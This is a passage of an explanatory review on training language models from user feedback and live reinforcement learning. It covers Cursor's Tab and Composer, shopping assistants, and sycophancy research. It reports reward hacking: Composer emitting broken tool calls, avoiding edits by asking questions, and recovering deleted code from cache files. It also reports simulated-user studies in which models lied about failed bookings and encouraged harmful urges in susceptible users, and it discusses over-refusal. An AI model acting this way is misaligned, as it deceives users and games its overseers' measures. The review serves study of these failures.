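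Ten people also judged 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the starting model 72.6% of the time, and the model trained on user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. With so few judgements, the 1.4-point difference is too small to show which variant is better. The participants were judging on behalf of strangers. Because they compared the trained models only with the starting model, their choices don't show how much of the improvement came from user feedback.

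In a separate comparison, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user test with filtering and only 2.5 without it. Reward models did the filtering, so the result depended on the judgements used to train those models as well as on the users' complaints.

Information about the user added little on standard benchmarks. User-based rewards raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.9% to 77.9%, but rewards without user information raised it to 77.0%. Rewrites guided by the user's complaint reached 35.2%, compared with 34.7% for rewrites made without it.

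Jin and colleagues also report that user-guided rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. For this experiment, the researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and had simulated users make comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Real users who ask a chatbot for help with mathematics often can't tell which step is wrong, so their comments would probably be less useful.

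### A negative result

Liu and colleagues found much less benefit from the content of complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, using either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they trained on new answers to random requests and used KTO on the original answers, labelled good or bad.

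GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on good-or-bad labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
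| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint to GPT-4o-mini produced the best models on MT-Bench but clearly worse ones on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. In the cycle-lane example, the model learns to add numbers that the prompt didn't ask for, which is useful when a request is vague but harmful when it is precise.

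### Why the results differ

Filtering is probably the largest cause of the difference between the two studies' results. Liu and colleagues used every rewrite, including those based on messages that weren't really complaints. When they tested their feedback detector on hand-labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Jin and colleagues gained just 2.5 points when they left out their filters, so the two sets of results largely agree for unfiltered feedback.

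The training methods also differed. Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate the new answers, while Jin and colleagues used DPO, which also trains the model to avoid what was wrong with the old ones. Imitation did worse in Jin and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o-mini was also much stronger than the models Liu and colleagues were training. Those models could learn something from almost any answer it wrote, so the complaints could help less.

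Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead, because their model judge often missed corrections that depended on feedback. Feedback led to more changes in content, while the judge favoured changes in style. This may explain another of Liu and colleagues' results, in which a reward model preferred the rewrites made with the complaint only 19% of the time, or 48% when it was also given the complaint.

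However, bias in the judge can't fully explain the training results. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, yet training on rewrites based on users' complaints raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. The difference between vague and precise requests fits this pattern better.

The evidence therefore suggests that the complaints themselves help modestly. In Meta's experiment, the complaints added 5.7 points on a test designed around individual users and about 1 point or less on general benchmarks. The much larger headline gains also depended on the reward models and on having Llama write better answers.

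### Reward models trained on conversations

A developer could also train the reward model on users' reactions instead of raters' preference pairs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *WildReward* with 186,000 examples from WildChat. A language model graded each user's reaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the researchers left out ambiguous reactions. A reply such as "Add some numbers" would probably receive a 2, the grade for corrections.

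The reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 2.5. This score can be interpreted on its own, whereas a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as length and style. The best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8%. On another test, RewardBench, the conventional models did better, with a top score of 95.1% against 86.0%. User reactions therefore seem especially useful for training a reward model to ignore superficial features, but they don't improve its scores on every test.

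Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6% when they generated new answers throughout training, but only to 58.6% when they prepared all the pairs in advance. With a conventional reward model and new answers, it rose to 60.4%. Because a reward model can score new answers, developers can still use old complaints to train a model after it has stopped writing the answers people complained about.

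The number of users mattered as well as the amount of data. Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the examples came from ten times as many people, with dataset size held equal. Jin and colleagues found that data from 1,268 users was more useful than the same amount from 10 users. A developer may therefore gain more from sampling a few conversations per user than from collecting everything its heaviest users write.

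A small number of bad labels can make a reward model much less safe. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the dataset, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without corrections to these labels, the smaller version of the reward model correctly preferred refusing unsafe requests only 28.5% of the time. Correcting them raised this to 90.4%, but also made the model more inclined to favour needless refusals. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

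### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rewritten answer nor a reward model. Their method calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, with and without the user's next message in the prompt. The training signal for a token is

log π(token | request, next message) − log π(token | request),

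where both probabilities also take into account the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the cycle-lane answer says that "many" people would benefit. If "many" has a probability of 0.20 normally but 0.05 when the prompt includes "Add some numbers", the signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. Training then makes the word less likely in that position. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

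Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 49.3% to 51.9%, with small gains on the other main benchmarks. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead raised the win rate to 50.7%, but performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. These gains are small, but they suggest that a model can learn from users' complaints even without an outside reward model to filter them.

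Imitating the logged answers worked far worse, cutting the AlpacaEval win rate of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 18.9%, probably because many of the answers came from older, weaker models. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to make the model behave unsafely.

### Purchases and complaints in a shopping agent

Some products record an outcome as well as a conversation. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They trained Qwen3-8B on users' purchases and their comments about the recommendations.

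For the first signal, they took about 7,000 sessions that had ended in a purchase and rewarded the model for ranking the purchased product highly. The reward was 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. For the second signal, they used 8,249 turns in which customers had rejected recommendations or revealed new preferences. The training method resembled Kleine Buening and colleagues', in which a copy of the model given the customer's next message guided the one without it.

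| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Complaints resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | about 55% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Complaints only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then complaints | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mainly improved the rankings, and complaints mainly improved the replies. The ranking result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's ratings. But the researchers tested the model on old logs, in which customers had already seen another version's recommendations. They didn't run an A/B test to see whether the new model helped people find better products or increased sales.

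The results on complaints are weaker because the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, both identified the feedback and judged whether the new replies dealt with it. In one example, a customer wanted an outfit that could arrive that day, but the original reply listed products due the next day. The trained model recommended sets from some of the same brands, said that 30-minute delivery was available for items sold by JD itself, and advised choosing items from JD's own warehouse to avoid delays. The published example gives no evidence that any of the sets could arrive that day, but the judge marked the complaint as resolved.

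## Training continuously on live user behaviour

JD.com's researchers trained their shopping agent on old logs. The code editor Cursor instead releases new versions of its models to users within hours and trains the next version on their reactions. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build around the start of December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The company's accounts of its method date from before the sale.

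### The loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with six steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to its users.
2. The editor records how users react to the model's work.
3. Software turns those reactions into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it earns a higher reward.
5. Cursor runs regression tests to see whether the new checkpoint does anything worse than the old one.
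6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts again.

The regression tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor drew from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tests can block a checkpoint that has lost a skill Cursor thought to test, but they don't catch new bad behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### When Tab should suggest nothing

Cursor first used this loop for Tab, its code-completion model. After every keystroke or cursor movement, Tab predicts the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when not to make one.

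One way to avoid showing unwanted suggestions is to add a separate filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to make a suggestion, because Tab had a much richer representation of the code.

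Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how rewards can teach this. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

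0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Suppose Cursor's Tab model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted then has an expected reward of p − 0.25. This is above 0 only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show the suggestion in exactly those cases. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t. Choosing t means deciding how much a bad suggestion harms the user. At 25%, three rejected suggestions cancel out one accepted suggestion. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion and other factors. Without an adjustment of this kind, Tab could get easy rewards by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

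The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that people didn't want. These are Cursor's own figures, and they don't measure whether programmers finished their work any faster.

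### Why the loop is short

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which lets the model act with some randomness and then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. If s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action and R is the reward, the direction in which to change the weights is the average of

R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the action more likely. The average has to run over actions chosen by the current policy. After one update, the logged actions come from a policy that Cursor has already replaced, so it deploys the new checkpoint to get fresh ones. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Meta collected judgements for Llama 2 in weekly batches.

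Developers can also keep the old data and reweight it. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.1 and the new one would take it with probability 0.5, the developer can count that record five times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that live systems record the probability of each action for this purpose, and often cap the weights so that a few unusual records don't dominate. When YouTube loosened its cap, one of its live metrics got 0.5% worse. Reweighting is much harder for long answers, because small changes in probability at each token can multiply into an enormous weight for the whole answer.

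Training on stale data can also push a good change too far. Suppose users respond well when a coding model writes shorter comments. If the developer keeps training on those same reactions, the comments will keep getting shorter, and the developer will have no new reactions to show that they are now too short.

### Why the batches are large

Even fresh reactions are noisy, because users keep or delete code for many reasons besides its quality. Suppose that when a model adds tests without being asked, the share of its edits that users keep rises from 80% to 80.5%. With 1,000 edits with added tests and 1,000 without, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 1.8 points, which would hide the effect. Detecting it reliably would take about 100,000 edits of each kind.

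Unless a product has a lot of traffic, a large batch of data takes so long to collect that it grows stale. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covered 25 to 33 million of them.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and works through multi-step tasks. Each cycle of live training used billions of tokens from user interactions and took about five hours, so Cursor could deploy several checkpoints in a day. Most users reacted to an edit within an hour.

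This live training refines a model that can already code. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions raised its score on CursorBench from 36.0% to 61.3%. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly closely, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Jackson and colleagues wanted to train on live use mainly to remove the error that comes from simulating users.

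They report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5, an earlier version:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Cursor measured them itself and published no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't explain how long an edit had to survive or whether the percentages are relative. With this much traffic, the changes are probably not due to chance. If users kept 80% of edits before and the increase was relative, about 7,700 independent edits per version would be enough to detect the increase in kept edits. The causes are less clear. People may have complained less partly because they waited less, so the drop in complaints may not be separate evidence of better code.

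### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and some of its calls don't work. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls from the training data. Composer then learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

This could happen even though the model didn't train on the discarded examples. Training made failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one, other actions became more likely. These included broken calls, and nothing pushed their probability back down. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

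In the other exploit, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned that it wouldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to a vague request, just as showing nothing is often right for Tab. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer's rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published the details of the quirk or the new formula.

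An exploit like this can make a success measure look better. Suppose an agent gets 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and users keep 90% of its edits on easy requests and 60% on hard ones. If it edits every time, users keep 78 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard requests, users keep 66 of 80 edits. The share of edits kept rises from 78% to 82.5%, but users keep 12 fewer edits. Cursor's figure for kept edits would be easier to interpret if the A/B results also included the share of requests that led to an edit.

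### Whether users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage of data collection and scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will react badly. Each attempted hack therefore alerts developers to a flaw they can fix.

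Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real user sessions removes this difference between the training environment and actual use.

Training on live use also removes some opportunities for reward hacking, because a customer who wants a new feature doesn't have a deleted copy of it for the model to find. In one kind of simulated task, by contrast, Cursor deletes a feature from a codebase and rewards the model for rebuilding it so that the original tests pass. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the definition of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a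 software interface it needed.

However, Cursor caught these tricks with monitoring software that uses AI agents, without needing users to complain. During the simulated training of Composer 2, its staff also noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such habits. Monitoring also revealed the clarifying questions in live use. Cursor doesn't describe how it discovered the broken tool calls, but the training data left out the examples in which users would have been disappointed. In the published cases, simulations and live use both produced hacks, and staff who were watching the model's behaviour found most or all of them.

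As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model, but a reward hack is by definition a case in which it doesn't. Users can expose a hack only if they notice the problem, they react to it, and their reaction is counted.

Programmers often keep merely tolerable code because replacing it would take too long. They can also miss mistakes, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did when they approved faulty programs. An edit that introduces a security hole may stay in a codebase for months because nobody has noticed it, and training that rewards kept edits would reinforce it. If somebody finds the hole after three months, a company that deploys a checkpoint every five hours could have deployed about 430 more by then. Immediate approval can mislead outside programming too, as OpenAI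 found with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

A developer can reduce this risk by having experts or security software inspect a sample of the edits that users kept. That brings back some of the labelling cost that live training was supposed to avoid, but the sample can be small compared with the traffic.

### An online shop that rewarded quality

Clicks have a similar weakness. An assistant at Alibaba's international shopping business shows customers follow-up questions they can click. Someone looking for running shoes might see a suggestion to search for pairs suited to flat feet. Customers click before seeing the answer, so a click measures how appealing the suggestion is, not whether the answer is useful. A new assistant also has few clicks to learn from. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that relied on more than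 20 million records of user interactions.

They used clicks only to get started. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate sets of suggestions in which a customer had clicked at least one. Then they switched to reinforcement learning, with a larger model scoring each suggestion on three qualities:

- Answerability: the assistant can deal with the question.
- Factuality: the question doesn't assume something false, such as an impossible price.
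- Information gain: the question adds something useful, such as a budget or a brand.

The reward multiplies the three scores, so a suggestion that scores zero on any of them gets no reward.

Sun and colleagues also found unclicked traffic useful. They had the model write several suggestions for each logged request, then selected the requests whose quality scores varied most. For example, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while four equal scores have a variance of 0. High variance suggests that the model can handle the request, but not reliably. They trained on these requests for several more rounds, and performance levelled off after the third.

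| Training | Requests for which every suggestion passed |
|---|---|
| None | 36.7% |
| Imitating clicked sets only | 50.5% |
| Quality reward only | 51.9% |
| Imitating clicked sets, then quality reward | 76.9% |
| The same, plus rounds on hard requests | 86.1% |

Clicks and quality scores worked better together than separately. Imitation alone added 13.8 points and the quality reward alone added 15.2, but the two together added 40.2. A different language model judged the results on the same three criteria that the reward used. Its judgements matched those of human annotators on 90.4% of a sample of 500 suggestions.

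The live results matter more because they include what customers bought. Compared with a simpler model that also used reinforcement learning, the final version increased chat activity by 6.81%, the number of buyers by 6.24%, orders by 8.47% and the total value of sales by 12.81%. These are again a company's own figures, without margins of error. They also don't show whether quality is a better reward than clicks, because none of the models in the main results was rewarded for clicks.

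Alibaba's system depends less on user reactions than Cursor's does, because after the initial training, customers mainly supply the requests and a scoring model supplies the rewards. Staff also add bad suggestions found in live use to the examples that guide the scoring model, so the company can correct a fault without waiting for enough clicks to reveal it.

### Other live loops

Outside language models, companies tend to use reinforcement learning for narrow tasks. In an advertising system at Meta, for example, it adjusts the settings of an existing bidding program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that live systems usually keep the surrounding software in place. This limits the damage a bad update can do. Tab fits this pattern well, since the worst it can do is make a poor suggestion, but Composer can edit files and run commands.

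Cursor's approach depends on having heavy user traffic. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a similar system for code completion, built by the developers of RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework. They modified an open-source coding assistant to report a rejection if the user didn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds or made another edit. They had too few users to train on, so they had DeepSeek-V3.1 score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model more than 20 times its size. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and the experiment shows only that the training software works, without providing evidence about learning from users.

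RLinf's developers also had to change the algorithm. Many current methods sample several answers to the same request and reward the ones that beat the group's average. A live user normally sees only one answer, so the developer has no other answers to compare it with. Without that comparison, the reward also reflects how hard the request was, which adds noise and is another reason to use large batches.

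*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies live training to personal agents, which learn from a user's corrections and repeated requests. Training runs on a separate server so the user doesn't have to wait for it. One person produces far less feedback than Cursor's users combined, but a correction can show the agent which part of its answer to change. The framework combines these detailed but uncommon signals with simpler judgements of whether an action worked.

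### What makes a live loop workable

*Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system that receives rewards should keep learning from them, because leaving people to decide when and how to update it gives up performance indefinitely. Cursor's experience supports frequent updates but also shows why people still need to supervise them. Its staff had to repair the reward twice, and an automatic loop would have kept rewarding the clarifying questions.

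User reactions have to be frequent enough to fill a large batch and fast enough to arrive before the model changes. Tab meets both conditions easily. Meeting them may be harder for Composer as it takes on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours or less often, although their feedback should be clearer because they will be judging finished work. If a job takes eight hours and the training cycle takes five, Cursor will have a newer checkpoint before users can judge the old one's work.

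Longer jobs also make it harder to tell which action earned the reward. A session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final score. To address this in Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model had gone wrong. It then trained the model without the hint to behave more like the model with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues used users' replies in much the same way, but Cursor has to identify the mistake and write the hint itself.

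Finally, the user's reaction has to depend on whether the model's work succeeded. A programmer who runs the model's code and keeps it has tested it at least once. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice may click thumbs-up within seconds, but the tax office might not find a mistake until the following year, and the chatbot's logs won't show the correction.

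## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please users

Training on users' thumbs-up clicks rewards a model for responses that users like when they click. Those responses usually help the user too. When they don't, the model can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can also learn to deceive them outright.

### When approval and interest part

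Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a simulated shop where customers' approval of a chatbot didn't match how well it served them. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see each product's specifications. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 set would have done scores 0.8.

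The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation. They trained another on feedback that simulated customers gave only after deciding whether to buy and finding out whether the product met their needs. Then 200 people tried the chatbots and rated the service out of 5, first straight after the chat and again once buyers had learned what they had bought. Buyers could also return the product.

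| Feedback used in training | Rating after the chat | Rating after the outcome | Outcome score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who compared the chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found them about equal, with the worse one slightly ahead. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did. Real requests seldom have an outcome this easy to check, so the difference between the chatbots is harder to notice in practice.

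### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the product's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

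OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding one reward can undo the effect of another. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the user reward has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, although neither reward has changed. The two answers tie when the user reward has one third of the weight. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

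The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

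The A/B test was a weak check on this model. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to get undeserved thumbs-up in training will get them in the test too.

OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Separating the effects of even three changes would mean training eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and OpenAI reports no such experiment. In its first note on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" but didn't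 separate the causes there either.

Later evidence makes it plausible that memory contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, though how much is unknown. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) and found that placing a user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

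### Simulated users who reward harm

Six months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examined where training on user approval could lead. The researchers used language models to play the users, because testing on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it in rounds with KTO, the method for learning from single good-or-bad labels. In each round, the simulated users reacted to the latest version of the model, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that had gone especially well or badly.

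| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The pleasant short-term result of having tried it | To leave out the drawbacks |
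| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well apart from some bad advice in the third situation. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned similar behaviour, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users would reward harmful encouragement. The background text implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It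 did this even without being told that the susceptible users were gullible. It learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned more approval than treating them alike.

Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none, and would have to read about 150 to bring that chance below 5%. In a general-purpose product where one conversation in a hundred resembled therapy, only one in 5,000 would be harmful.

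Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the bad behaviour either. Training on exploitable feedback often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests unchanged, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. The tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

### Safeguards that helped and backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy chats. But the examples improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

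The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could train on them. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, vetoes stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never realise that the model raised these doubts because its booking tool was broken, whereas they would eventually discover a missing ticket.

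In the therapy and political conversations, the vetoes removed much of the harmful material from the training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases that the filter let through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related risk, that training models to give true answers can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

Reading the model's reasoning helped only somewhat. When Williams and colleagues gave the therapy model a hidden space to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor looking for openly malicious plans would have found few, although the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit.

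The researchers chose the situations and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a real product. They call the advice situation unrealistic. But the result about the 2% requires only that some people behave like the simulated users, that the model can tell who they are, and that they give enough feedback to affect training. In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, the change was broad enough for the company to notice it within days.

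### What real users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns among users of Anthropic's Claude. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that risked leading users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

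They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms were rated thumbs-up more often than average. So were conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it.

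This matches what Liang and colleagues found in the simulated shop. People rate an answer lower once they notice that it harmed them, but they don't notice the harm from a belief they don't know is false. However, the data can't show that users preferred the risky answers, because users didn't rate safer answers to the same messages. The ratings also covered whole conversations and came only from users who chose to give them.

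*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one example reported by The Decoder, a user asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

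In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. In the study's 2025 preprint, which covered two experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing a model by any of these measures would have picked the one that made people less willing to repair their conflicts.

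### Whether paid raters avoid the problem

Raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to enjoy being agreed with. They are also harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. Raters who hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, are an exception because they may reveal what they like to hear.

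Weaknesses that raters share can be enough to teach a model to please users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the data encouraged both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

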